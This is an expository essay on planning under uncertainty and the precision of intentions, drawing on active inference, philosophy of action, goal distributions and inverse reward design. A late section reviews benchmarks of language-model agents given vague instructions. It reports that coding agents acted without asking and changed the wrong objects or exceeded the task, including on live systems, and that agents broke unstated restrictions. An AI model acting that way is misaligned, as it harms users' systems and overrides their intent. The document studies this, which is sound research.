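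In *Strong Probabilistic Planning*, Pereira, Barros and Cozman present an algorithm with two stages. The first uses the strong preimage to remove actions that lead to cycles or dead ends, leaving an MDP in which every policy is strong and optimal in the worst case. The second uses the probabilities to choose the policy that is best on average. In the crossing example, only the detour would remain after the first stage, so the second would have nothing to choose between.

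### Optimism in planning as inference

Methods that plan by probabilistic inference can make the same mistake. A common approach treats success as something the agent has already observed and infers which actions led to it. But the agent then also infers that chance events turned out the way success required. For example, if it assumes that it crossed the ice and reached the hut, it concludes that the ice held.

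According to Tolpin, the problem arises because these methods apply the exponential function to the reward of each possible trip before averaging, whereas the expected reward is an average of the rewards themselves. Suppose the rewards in the crossing example are ten times larger, which should not affect the choice of route. At p = 0.6, the ice receives a weight of 0.6 × e⁹ + 0.4 × e⁻¹, or about 4,860, and the detour e⁷, or about 1,100. The agent prefers the ice by more than four to one, although the expected reward is 5 for the ice and 7 for the detour. With the original rewards, it would slightly prefer the detour. As the rewards grow, the method increasingly values the ice as if it were certain to hold, just as all-outcomes determinization does.

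Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) analyse this problem in *What type of inference is planning?* and propose a correction. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, explain that uncorrected inference can commit an agent to lucky outcomes that its actions cannot bring about. The correction adds a term that penalizes randomness in the agent's actions, and minimizing the corrected objective is equivalent to maximizing expected reward. Nuijten and colleagues show that active inference needs both this correction and the terms that make an agent seek information.

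Random transitions also cause trouble for agents that compare fixed sequences of actions, because such an agent does not take into account that it will be able to react. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* compares such sequences with policies, which do allow for reactions, in a "Reactivity Maze". One of two locations is the correct goal, and a cue reveals which. But when the agent leaves the cue, it lands at random on one of five locations, so the right next move depends on where it lands. The correct goal pays 1, a wrong location costs 1 and a safe exit pays 0.33. (A control knob that makes moves less reliable gives access to the safe exit.)

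With the knob at its most reliable setting, any fixed move after the cue reaches the correct goal with probability 1/5. Its expected reward is −0.6, so the safe exit looks better. But an agent that expects to see where it lands can count on a reward of 1.

Standard active inference scores fixed sequences. Over 200 episodes, it visited the cue in 66 percent and reached the correct goal in 61 percent. Sophisticated inference, which anticipates how the agent will react to what it sees, reached the goal in 94 percent of episodes, and the new method reached it in all of them. In a second maze with deterministic transitions, all three methods succeeded every time.

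Replanning only partly made up for the weakness of fixed sequences. The standard agent could use what it learned at the cue, but in a third of episodes it never went there. Inductive planning avoids this weakness because its sets cover every state from which the goal is reachable, so the agent knows how to continue after an unexpected outcome. However, it wrongly assumes that the agent can get a favourable outcome whenever it needs one.

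### When determinization is harmless

Determinization loses nothing if every action has only one possible result. It can also work well when actions are unreliable, as long as the agent can recover. In one 2006 competition domain, elevator moves could end in the wrong position half the time, and the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan still succeeded in 93 percent of attempts.

But recovery takes time. Suppose a fall through the ice only returns the agent to the start. The agent then needs 1/p attempts on average, so the ice route is worth 1 − 0.1/p. At p = 0.6 its value is 0.83, which is higher than the detour's, so inductive planning gives the right choice. At p = 0.15 its value is 0.33, less than half that of the detour. Without dead ends, determinization is therefore harmless only if the route with the fewest steps also has the highest value when failed attempts are counted.

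Replanning can waste effort even when the first guess is sensible. *POrTAL* (2025) describes a robot looking for a cup that is probably on a desk but may be on the kitchen table. FF-Replan generally sends the robot to the desk first and back to the kitchen if the cup is not there. It would be better to check the kitchen table on the way to the desk.

Even with dead ends, determinization is harmless if all routes carry the same risk, or if the risk is small compared with what the shortcut saves. On the ice, this means p above 0.8. Even small risks add up on longer routes. A 1 percent chance of a dead end at each move becomes a 47 percent chance over 64 moves, which is how far ahead Friston and colleagues' agent could plan in the Tower of Hanoi.

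## Whether a stated intention must already be precise

Friston and colleagues call intended states "stipulatively precise", because anyone who intends to act must already have settled the result "with a certain degree of precision". Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. An agent that intends something has specified the intended outcome with a certain degree of precision.
2. That degree of precision is enough to single out a state in the agent's model.
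3. Inductive planning needs a goal that singles out a state in the agent's model.
4. So an agent that intends something has the kind of goal that inductive planning needs.

Friston and colleagues don't state premise 2, but the argument fails without it, because "a certain degree" may be low. For example, someone who intends to spend the summer abroad has ruled out staying at home, but may not have chosen a country.

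"Stipulatively" could also mean that the designer stipulates the goal. In the simulations, the researchers typed in the target square of the maze and the target arrangement of the balls, so those goals were as precise as they could be. But this reading would apply to any program with a typed-in goal, and it would not explain why the assumption is reasonable for agents in general. Friston and colleagues give a reason based on what it takes to intend something, a question in the philosophy of action.

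Whether an intention singles out one state also depends on how finely the model divides up the world. Suppose one of the four balls in the Tower of Hanoi is red, and a player intends to get it to the bottom of the left tower. This intention is clear, yet 60 of the 360 arrangements satisfy it. In a model that recorded only the red ball's position, exactly one state would satisfy the same intention.

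### Partial plans and partial intentions

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that intentions are plans. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, he distinguishes an intention from even the strongest desire because an intention commits the agent. People normally keep an intention without reconsidering it, and they reason from it about what else to do. This lets them coordinate with others and with their own later selves, and decide some things before a time when they won't be able to think clearly. Their plans are typically partial because they often have to commit before they know the details, and they fill in the gaps as circumstances change.

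Many of these gaps don't harm inductive planning. A hiker may decide in March to visit the hut in June but wait to choose a route until they can see the ice. Only the means are left open, and finding them is the planner's job.

Gaps in the goal are more of a problem. Suppose someone intends to give a friend a birthday present but hasn't decided what to give. The induction can't start until it is settled which states count as success. If every state in which the friend has a present counts, the algorithm will plan to get whichever present takes the fewest steps to obtain, but people usually leave the choice open so that they can pick something better later.

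Intentions for the future always leave something open because, as Donald Davidson argues in *Intending* (1978), they cannot pick out a particular action that doesn't exist yet. Davidson takes such an intention to be a judgement that any action of a certain kind would be desirable, given what the agent believes about the future. A person who intends to eat something sweet does not intend to eat a poisoned sweet, but "unless it is poisoned" isn't part of the intention either. The person assumes it isn't poisoned. Davidson thinks it would be a mistake to write such conditions into the intention, since they are endless and nobody could foresee them all.

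An agent whose goal is a fixed list of states has to handle these conditions somewhere. If its model distinguishes ordinary sweets from poisoned ones, the list must either include or omit the state of having eaten a poisoned sweet. Friston and colleagues' program also removes transitions into states the agent strongly dislikes, so the agent's ordinary preferences could exclude that state instead. Both methods work only for dangers the model already represents.

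The philosopher Richard Holton argues that intentions can be partial. His main example is a tree that has fallen across a driveway. The owner might lever the tree aside, saw it up or call a tree company, and starts on one option while keeping the others in reserve. According to Holton, the owner partially intends each option, much as someone can partially believe each of several explanations. In a review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, Ginet points out that one could equally describe the owner as having one full intention, to clear the driveway, and a series of fallbacks.

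On either description, the goal is precise and the uncertainty is about the means, so the example does little to weaken Friston and colleagues' argument. An inductive planner would behave somewhat like the owner, because it plans again after every move and would try another method if the lever failed. The two differ when it helps to pursue several goals at once. Someone who would be happy with either of two jobs may prepare for both interviews. An inductive planner with both jobs among its intended states would prepare only for the one it could get in fewer steps, because it penalizes every move that doesn't bring that job closer.

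### A set of acceptable states

Friston and colleagues could reply that an unspecific intention is still precise in a weaker sense, because it determines which states are acceptable. It is clear whether the friend has a present, and which 60 arrangements have the red ball in the right place. The algorithm already accepts several intended states and heads for the nearest, and the Pong agent had an intended state for every way of hitting the ball. On this reading, Premise 2 would require only that an intention divide the model's states into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

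This covers many ordinary intentions. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) describes a commuter who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven shops that sell it. No particular shop is necessary, but a commuter who has passed six has to stop at the seventh. The acceptable states are those in which the commuter arrives home with milk, and if every shop is equally convenient, it doesn't matter which one the planner picks.

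Sets can also represent conditional intentions. In Davidson's example, a guest intends to leave a party early if the music is too loud. The acceptable states are those in which the music was too loud and the guest left early, and all those in which it was never too loud. Intentions about the journey take slightly more work. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a pedestrian intends not to be hit by a car on the way home. This intention concerns more than the pedestrian's final location, so the designer can add a record of accidents to the state and accept only states in which the pedestrian is at home and the record is empty.

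### Goals with no clear boundary

The reply assumes that every state is either in the set or outside it. Tenenbaum and Raffman claim that most human projects have no such sharp boundary. Their main example is writing a book, where both what counts as good enough and how long the author may take are vague. Even baking a cake has no exact standard of success.

Because of this vagueness, no single moment of work determines whether a project gets finished. An author who puts down the newspaper on a Sunday afternoon to go back to work could have read one more article and still finished the book. The same is true of every other working moment, yet an author who always read one more article would never finish. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that the project requires the author to do enough work overall and permits, but does not require, work at any given moment. The commuter's errand is different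 because the commuter can't complete it after passing the last shop.

Inductive planning works backwards step by step from completion, so it has trouble with a project like writing an adequate book. If no single page turns an inadequate book into an adequate one, there is no fact about which states are one step from completion.

The designer can still draw a line. Suppose the model grades the book from 0 to 100, each month of work adds one point, and the designer accepts any book graded 70 or above. The agent aims for the nearest acceptable state, a book graded exactly 70. If the line were at 60, the agent would fulfil its intention ten months earlier, with a book graded ten points lower, and any further improvement would depend on its ordinary preferences. The choice of line decides which book the agent aims for, even though the meaning of "good" gives no reason to choose 70 over 60. An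 arbitrary line would matter much less to a planner that considered whether another month's improvement was worth the work.

In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Richard Yetter Chappell argues that the vagueness is in the words people use to describe their goals rather than in the goals themselves. An author, for example, wants to write a better book and to spend less time on it, and trades one off against the other. A shepherd who builds a cairn to find the way in the hills cares whether the stones will be visible, not whether they count as a "cairn". Chappell allows one possible exception, a child on a first flight who wants to be inside a cloud. The child cares about clouds as such, and it may be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

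Chappell's view would preserve precision but not the set of acceptable states. If the author's real goal is a graded desire, it can be exact without dividing books into acceptable and unacceptable ones. That desire would belong with the agent's ordinary preferences, or in a goal distribution that gives better books more probability, and the true-or-false induction can't start from either.

Luke Elson makes a different objection in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. Tenenbaum and Raffman think vague projects require radical changes to the theory of rational choice. Elson replies that this doesn't follow if the projects are merely instances of the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. One of Elson's examples, which Chappell also discusses, is a person who wants a restful night but wants to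 stay up as late as that allows. One more minute never seems to matter, and the person ends up awake all night.

Elson may be right that standard decision theory can handle such cases, because it needs only a value for each outcome, and the value of a night's sleep can fall slightly with every lost minute. Inductive planning instead needs a yes or no for each outcome, so the paradox of the heap affects it directly.

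### Intending and expecting

In active inference, Friston and colleagues represent an intention as a prior belief about the final state. The maze agent, for example, believed in advance that it would visit the target square. A precise intention assigns probability 1 to the intended state, so taken literally, it is complete certainty of success.

People often intend things without this certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Davidson's best-known example, a man who tries to make ten carbon copies as he writes. He presses hard but can't tell whether the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. If they are, he is making ten copies intentionally, even though he doesn't know it and may doubt it.

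Davidson's main argument against equating intending with believing is that the reasons for each differ. A sailor who sees a squall coming intends to reduce sail because otherwise the boat may capsize. The squall and the danger are good reasons to reduce sail, but in themselves they are not evidence that the sailor will do it.

Other philosophers think that intention involves belief. Paul Grice noticed that it sounds odd to say "I intend to do it, but I might not". J. David Velleman's early theory defines intentions as self-fulfilling expectations. People want to understand what they are doing, so once they expect to do something, they have a motive to make the expectation true. The theory explains why people can rely on their own intentions when they plan. Holton (2009) points out in the lecture notes *Velleman on Intention* that Bratman, who denies that intending requires a belief in success,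 has more difficulty explaining this.

Velleman answers the carbon-copy case by saying that the man intends only to try. One difficulty, raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if the man tries and fails, it seems wrong to say that he did what he intended. The same entry describes someone who intends to post some bills on the way to work but is too forgetful to believe it will happen. This person may not even expect to try.

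Kieran Setiya defends a weaker connection. Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, quotes Setiya's condition that a person who does something intentionally either believes that they are doing it or is more confident of it than they would otherwise be. The condition can also be met if the person does it by doing something else of which this is true. The man with the carbon paper can meet the condition because he may think success unlikely but still more likely than if he had not been trying.

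Bratman objects that Velleman's theory turns too many beliefs into motives. If people tend to fulfil their own expectations, someone who expects to mispronounce a word or trip over a step should be motivated to do so.

Inductive planning avoids Bratman's objection by storing the intended state separately from the forecasts. On the ice at p = 0.6, the agent forecasts a 40 percent chance of falling but does nothing to cause a fall, because the pit is not among its intended states. Inductive planning can also represent the man with the carbon paper. Suppose he gives himself a 40 percent chance of making ten legible copies if he presses hard and a 20 percent chance if he writes normally. With the penalty of 6.9 from the earlier examples, the expected penalty is 4.1 for pressing hard and 5.5 for writing normally. If the plans are otherwise equal, he is about four times as likely to press hard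 as to write normally, although he expects to fail either way.

This works because the intended state does not function as a forecast. If it did, it would contradict the agent's transition model. At p = 0.6, the agent chooses the ice over the detour by about 63 to one, so the transition model gives it about a 61 percent chance of reaching the hut, while its prior over the final state gives it a 100 percent chance.

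Grice called belief formed by decision alone "licensed wishful thinking". Defenders sometimes answer that such a belief is justified when the person knows that the intention will be effective, since the decision itself then supplies the evidence. An agent that intends to reach the hut by the detour meets this condition, because the detour never fails. Arrival therefore has a probability of one under both the intention and the forecast. On the ice route the two differ, because intending to arrive doesn't affect whether the ice holds. A precise intention can therefore double as an accurate expectation only if the agent has a plan that it knows is nearly certain to work. Stipulating the goal doesn't guarantee that such a plan exists, so the argument about goals depends here on the argument about transitions.

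### Desires in active inference

Critics have raised a more general version of this problem, that active inference seems to use beliefs where it should use desires. According to the theory, when someone reaches for a mug, the brain predicts, falsely, that the hand is already there, and reflexes then move the hand until the prediction comes true. Meanwhile, the brain has to give less weight to signals from the hand, which would otherwise correct the prediction. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), Yon, Heyes and Press object that a single state cannot represent both that the hand is at one's side and that one would like it to be at the mug. People seem to keep track of both, since they can correct a reach midway when something disturbs it. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) raises the same difficulty for speech.

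Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, answer that models of motor control may have no place for desires, but models of decision-making do, even though everything in the mathematics is called a belief. An agent in a decision-making model has one distribution for the outcomes it prefers and another for the outcomes it predicts under each plan. The first represents what the agent desires and how strongly. The agent can therefore want to reach the hut while expecting to end up in the pit.

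This defence applies to inductive planning because it is a model of decision-making, so the intended state can be an aim with the mathematical form of a belief. But the defence also removes a reason for thinking that intentions must be precise. An agent that is certain it will arrive needs good evidence, because its belief is false if it doesn't. It can aim to arrive without such evidence, but having that aim doesn't show that the agent knows how likely it is to succeed.

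Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum object that once predictive theories distinguish beliefs from desires, they resemble reinforcement learning and Bayesian decision theory, and lose the economy of explaining everything with one kind of state. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) considers the distinction unnecessary and describes desire as a form of inference that starts from the agent's feelings and ends with its confidence in particular courses of action. On both views, active inference would still have to explain how an agent can aim at something it thinks unlikely.

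### Whether a baby can intend

Friston and colleagues' definition implies that a baby cannot act intentionally, and they also apply it to neural networks that nobody can explain. They suggest that insects may plan by predicting what they will sense but do not form intentions, whereas mammals might.

Most people would say that a baby who reaches for a rattle, misses and reaches again is trying to get the rattle. Friston and colleagues could instead say that the baby may prefer certain sensations, such as the feel of the rattle, and choose movements likely to produce them. Their Tower of Hanoi agent without an intended state worked this way and solved problems of up to four moves. They say they chose their definitions of "sentient" and "intentional" to fit their models, so they do not necessarily disagree with a parent who says the baby wants the rattle.

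But the special definition weakens the argument for precise goals. If "intentional" means planning backwards from a precise state in a precise model, then intentions are precise by definition. The assumption is then reasonable for every agent that meets it, but the definition doesn't help identify those agents. If the word has its ordinary meaning, premise 1 is a substantial claim about people, but babies and authors with half-formed plans have intentions without precise goals.

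Adults can also intend things without a precise belief about the state they are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a patient recovering from paralysis who tries to clench a fist behind their back while the hand is numb. The patient can't feel whether the fist is closing and may not believe that it is, yet seems to be clenching it intentionally. Inductive planning can cope with some uncertainty of this kind. In the corridor, an agent that was 90 percent sure of its room still favoured the right direction, though only by about two to one. Its behaviour becomes less directed as its uncertainty grows, with no obvious point at which it stops intending to reach room 5.

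Friston and colleagues also mention that an agent could learn its intended states from experience by keeping counts of them, as it does for transitions. Its goals would then start out spread over many states and become concentrated over time. A baby's goals might develop in a similar way. If so, an agent would have goals of some kind before they became precise.

Premise 1 does establish that an intention must have some content. An agent for which every outcome would count equally as success doesn't intend anything, so an intention has to favour some outcomes over others. "Somewhere abroad" and "a good book" both do this, although neither picks out a single state, and "a good book" doesn't even determine a set with a definite boundary. An agent that intends an outcome still needs an accurate transition model to know how likely it is to succeed.

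## Goals as sets and distributions of states

A planner can work with an intention like "somewhere abroad" if someone puts it into a suitable form. Suppose there are now two huts beyond the ice, one to the north and one to the south, and the agent would be equally happy in either. A designer could write this goal in four ways:

| Form of the goal | Example | What makes a plan good |
|---|---|---|
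| One state | the north hut | a high chance of reaching that state |
| A set of states | either hut | a high chance of ending in the set |
| A distribution over states | north hut 0.5, south hut 0.5 | predictions that match the distribution |
| A utility for each state | 1 for either hut, 0 for the pit | a high average utility |

A robot's goal is usually a single target point with a tolerance, and the robot succeeds if it stops within that tolerance. Conkey and Hermans (2020) object in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* that the tolerance lumps together imprecise movement, noisy sensors and doubt about where the target is. They prefer to represent a goal as a probability distribution over states. Putting all the probability on one state gives a single-state goal, and spreading it evenly over a region gives a set. A distribution can also describe a goal that the robot has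 to estimate, such as the position of a moving object.

### Goals that rule out failure

As a formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between prediction and goal is

KL(q‖p*) = Σ q(s) · ln( q(s) / p*(s) )

where q(s) is the predicted probability of ending in state s and p*(s) is the intended one. The formula divides by p*(s), which causes trouble when the goal is as concentrated as possible. With a single hut as the goal, and a probability of zero for the pit, every plan that might end in the pit has an infinite divergence:

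| Intended probability of the pit | Plan that never fails | Plan that fails 1% of the time | Plan that fails 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 2.09 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.08 | 4.85 |

If the goal gives the pit zero probability, every route that risks the pit gets an infinite score, so the agent cannot tell a good risk from a terrible one. It can still choose the detour, which never fails, but it would do so even if the detour took a year and the ice held 999 times in 1,000. If every route carried some risk, it would have no basis for choosing. Giving the pit a probability of 0.001 solves this. Inductive planning also avoids infinite scores, because its penalty is finite.

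Conkey and Hermans instead avoid the division by zero by swapping the two distributions. KL(p*‖q) averages over the agent's intended states and divides by their predicted probabilities. For a single intended state it equals −ln q(s), so the plan that fails 1 percent of the time scores 0.01 and the one that fails 40 percent of the time scores 0.51.

The swap doesn't work as well for a set. If the goal gives each of the two huts a probability of one half, a plan that is certain to reach the north hut gives the south hut a probability of zero, so its divergence is infinite even though it is a good plan. Conkey and Hermans equate the swapped measure for a set with the probability of reaching the set, but the measure averages logarithms over the set's members and therefore penalizes any plan that is unlikely to reach some of them. In one of their navigation tests, the goal distribution had two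 peaks, and the plan made with the swapped measure ended between them.

### Matching is not indifference

The original divergence is less strict, but it also misrepresents the intention to reach either hut. A path that leads to the north hut for certain scores ln 2, or 0.69, while a ferry that lands at each hut with probability 0.5 scores 0, a perfect match. The agent therefore prefers the ferry, even though both plans satisfy the intention equally well. The risk term in expected free energy is a divergence of this kind, so an active inference agent that can see its state would prefer the ferry too.

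Splitting the divergence in two shows where the preference comes from:

KL(q‖p*) = −Σ q(s) · ln p*(s) − H(q)

The first part, the cross-entropy, is 0.69 for both the path and the ferry, so an agent that minimized it alone would be indifferent between them, as intended. H(q) is the entropy of the prediction, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. The formula subtracts H(q), so unpredictability improves an action's score.

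Conkey and Hermans tested both measures on a simulated ball. The planner chose where and how fast to release the ball, which then rolled towards a target area without further control. Part of the surface disturbed the ball's motion. The goal was a bell-shaped distribution around the target. The planner that minimized the divergence sent the ball close to the disturbance, because this scattered the final positions about as widely as the goal distribution. The planner that minimized cross-entropy avoided the disturbance, and its balls stopped in a tight cluster around the centre.

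Which plan is better depends on why the goal is a distribution. A team of robots that has to cover an area should spread out, and matching the distribution achieves that. But Conkey and Hermans define a goal distribution as the robot's belief about which states satisfy the goal. If the target's position is uncertain, scattering the ball adds error on top of that uncertainty, and the ball will land closer to the target on average under the cross-entropy plan.

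Minimizing cross-entropy is the same as maximizing an average utility, with ln p*(s) as the utility of state s. The probabilities in the goal therefore determine how bad a fall is compared with a longer walk. In the original crossing example, the hut is worth 1 more than the pit and each step costs 0.1. To reproduce this, the goal has to give the hut a probability of 0.73 and the pit 0.27. With 0.999 and 0.001, a fall costs 6.9, and the agent takes the ice only if it holds with a probability above 0.97, where the original threshold was 0.8. A designer who writes 0.999 just to make the goal precise also makes the agent much more cautious. (Inductive planning uses a penalty of the same size but attaches it to the next state and not the final one, which is why it favoured the ice.)

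The less concentrated goal works only if the agent minimizes cross-entropy. An agent that minimized divergence would try to match the probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, so it would look for a route on which it fell 27 percent of the time.

### When the target itself is ambiguous

An agent may also be unsure which distribution to aim for. Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, study an agent that minimizes an expected cost plus the divergence of its predictions from a reference model. The reference model may describe how the world normally behaves, or it may describe a desired configuration and so serve as a goal distribution.

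Shafiei and colleagues let this reference vary within a "ball" of all distributions whose divergence from a nominal one is below a chosen limit. They allow only references that give nonzero probability to every outcome the environment can produce, so the zeros discussed above cannot occur. The agent picks the policy that does best against the least favourable reference in the ball. The environment's transition probabilities stay fixed, so this is a different problem from robustness to unknown dynamics.

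Finding the least favourable reference is hard because the divergence curves upwards as the reference moves away from the prediction in any direction. Suppose the agent predicts a 40 percent chance of ending in the pit, and the reference may give the pit any probability from 0.05 to 0.7. The divergence is zero at 0.4 and rises to 0.56 at 0.05 and 0.19 at 0.7. A search that starts at 0.5 and always moves uphill stops at the local peak at 0.7 and misses the true worst case at 0.05. The agent can check both ends when there are two outcomes, but hundreds of states produce too many extremes to check. This kind of problem is called non-convex. In more familiar robust planning problems, the uncertain probabilities only weight a fixed list of costs, so the objective is linear and has no local peaks that fall short of the worst case.

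Shafiei and colleagues rewrite the objective as the difference of two convex functions and improve the answer step by step. They state that the method converges to a solution, but their proof sketch shows only that it reaches a point that no small change improves. The upper end in the example is also such a point, so the agent could still underestimate the worst case.

Shafiei and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum that the agent had to hold upright. The nominal reference was a narrow distribution around the upright position at rest, and the permitted ambiguity grew with the pendulum's speed and the force applied. This growth should favour gentle corrections, because the policy avoids actions with a large worst-case divergence. Over 100 simulations, the policy kept the pendulum upright. They do not report how a policy that used only the nominal reference would have done,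 so the test shows that the method works but not that it does better than ignoring the ambiguity.

### Inferring what the designer wanted

Preparing for the worst version of a goal makes sense if the agent has no other information about the goal. But the agent often has more information, because a person chose the goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats this as a separate case, in which the agent maximizes but a designer holds the preferences and judges the results by what the designer observes.

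In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues propose that the agent should treat its given reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Designers usually have certain situations in mind and choose a reward that works in them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the assumption that a designer is likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour that is truly good in the training environment. The agent can then use Bayes' rule to infer which true rewards would have led the designer to choose the given one.

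Suppose the designer of the crossing agent tested it only on summer maps, which have no ice and no pit. The written reward for the pit is 0, but no test depended on that number, so the agent might consider 0 and −10 equally likely. On ice that holds with probability 0.9, crossing is worth 0.8 if the pit is worth 0, and −0.2 if it is worth −10. The average is 0.3, so the agent takes the detour, which is worth 0.7, whereas an agent that took the written reward literally would cross.

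If the designer had tested the agent on this ice and approved when it crossed, a value of −10 for the pit would be implausible, because crossing beats the detour only if the pit is worth more than −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this kind of inference with risk-averse planning in new environments, and report that doing so can reduce the side effects of a badly written reward.

The agent could also ask for the value of the pit. It would then cross in one case and take the detour in the other, for an average of 0.75. The answer therefore adds 0.05, equivalent to half a step, so asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for it is smaller than that.

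### Language-model agents with incomplete instructions

Agents built on language models often face this choice, because people rarely state everything they want. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines 203 research questions that three junior researchers rewrote after seeing an agent's first answer. In 176 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first.

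To measure what such gaps cost, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, took 48 computer tasks and made parts of the instructions vague or removed them. They tested five models, each in four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context), for a total of 20,160 runs. The evaluation always used the original, complete task:

| Instructions | Success | Estimated success if users answered the agents' questions |
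|---|---|---|
| Complete | 76.5% | – |
| Goal vague | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Restrictions vague | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents asked for clarification in only 9 to 11 percent of runs with incomplete instructions in three of the harnesses, and in 27 percent in the fourth. Nobody answered their questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by replacing each run that contained a question with the same system's results on the complete task. Even with this method, which generously assumes that one question brings out everything missing, answers would hardly help with missing restrictions. An agent can finish a job without noticing that a restriction is missing, but it may notice a missing goal because it doesn't know what to produce. Agents finished 77.5 percent of the tasks with missing restrictions, slightly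 more than with complete instructions, and broke the missing restrictions each time.

Guessing can also do damage. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a software project, each worded in 32 ways. The agents could act without asking permission. Depending on the system, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, which was more than half of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction named its target exactly, 68 percent of the agents' actions were correct and within bounds. With the vaguest descriptions, which fitted several objects, only 9 percent were, and three quarters affected the wrong object.

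These agents treated uncertainty about the goal as indifference. "The old branch" may fit five branches, but the user has one of them in mind. A planner might store all five as a set of acceptable states, as inductive planning would. The set doesn't record whether the user would accept any of the five or the agent doesn't know which one the user means, so the planner treats them as interchangeable and heads for the nearest.

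Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often when the target was vaguer, but not when the stakes were higher. Agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0 percent when it would affect shared or live systems. The share of runs in which they asked ranged from 1.7 to 44.5 percent. This share depended on the harness as well as the model. One model asked in 32 percent of runs in its maker's harness and in 11 percent in another.

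Agents can recover much of the loss by asking questions. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks and let agents question a simulated user. On one set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 47 percent of the time without questions, 78 percent with them, and 100 percent when the instructions were complete. GPT-5.2 gained about as much but asked in 97 percent of its attempts, and each of its questions helped less than half as much as one from Claude Opus 4.5. Both models date from late 2025.

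Questions also take up the user's time, and agents can partly account for this. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, rather than someone sitting beside it waiting to answer, it asked 124 questions over 300 attempts instead of 266, and its average score improved by 16.7 points instead of 25.6. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for an agent that turns written briefs into engineering designs. Letting the agent ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete. Limiting it to points it had itself marked as assumptions removed those 45 questions but lost three correct results.

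More recent models still ask poor questions. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on web tasks reworded by simulated users of different ages and backgrounds. Average task completion fell from 0.69 with the original instructions to 0.44 with the reworded ones. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24 percent of the questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its score on the reworded tasks, which went from 0.434 to 0.421.

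Missing information explains only part of that drop. Of the cases where an agent did worse than with the original instructions, 17 percent involved only requirements the user never mentioned. In 60 percent, the agent worked on what the user had asked for but got something wrong. In another 11 percent, the user had asked the agent to stop for a review, and the automatic check wrongly counted the unfinished task as a failure.

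Instead of asking, an agent can state an assumption and carry on. The research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually didn't notice that anything was missing, and when they did, they mostly stated an assumption. In three of four conditions, their answers lost more quality than those of agents that had noticed nothing. Agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, so this doesn't prove that stating assumptions is harmful. The citations remained as reliable as before, so a user could receive a well-supported answer to the wrong question.

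Models seem able to learn when to ask. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models had difficulty telling incomplete programming tasks from complete ones, although their results improved by up to 74 percent when they consulted the user. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) reports that a mid-sized model became better at judging when it needed help after training that rewarded it for the quality of its questions. The training method in *CLEAT* (2026) produced an agent that asks for clarification on 86 percent of vague instructions. Across both vague and complete instructions, it decides correctly whether to ask in 84 percent of cases, and in the other 16 percent it asks needlessly or guesses.

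## Whether learning makes a transition model precise

An agent that intends to reach the hut still has to find out whether the ice will hold. Friston and colleagues argue that learning gives an agent precise knowledge of this kind. In steps, the argument is:

1. An agent that learns by minimizing expected free energy maximizes the mutual information between successive states.
2. When this mutual information is as high as possible, each state has one nearly certain successor.
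3. So learning gives the agent the nearly certain transitions that inductive planning needs.

Their derivation covers only part of premise 1. It shows that the expected free energy of an observation model falls as the mutual information between states and observations rises, apart from a term for the agent's preferences. They state the same result for successive states without deriving it. Their simulations don't settle whether learning makes a transition model precise either. The researchers gave the Pong agent its transition model, and the Tower of Hanoi agent learned its own in a puzzle where every move has only one result.

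### What mutual information measures

For successive states, the mutual information is

I(s; s′) = H(s′) − H(s′ | s)

H(s′) is the entropy of the next state when the current state is unknown, and H(s′ | s) is the entropy that remains once the current state is known. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. Inductive planning needs H(s′ | s) to be close to zero, but mutual information also depends on H(s′).

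Suppose an agent begins half its trips at the edge of the ice and half at the last stop of the detour, and always steps towards the hut:

| Chance that the ice holds | H(s′) | H(s′ given s) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the ice always holds, every transition is certain, but the mutual information between where the agent came from and where it ends up is zero. The agent always reaches the hut, so you can't tell from its arrival where it came from. The mutual information is higher if the ice fails 40 percent of the time.

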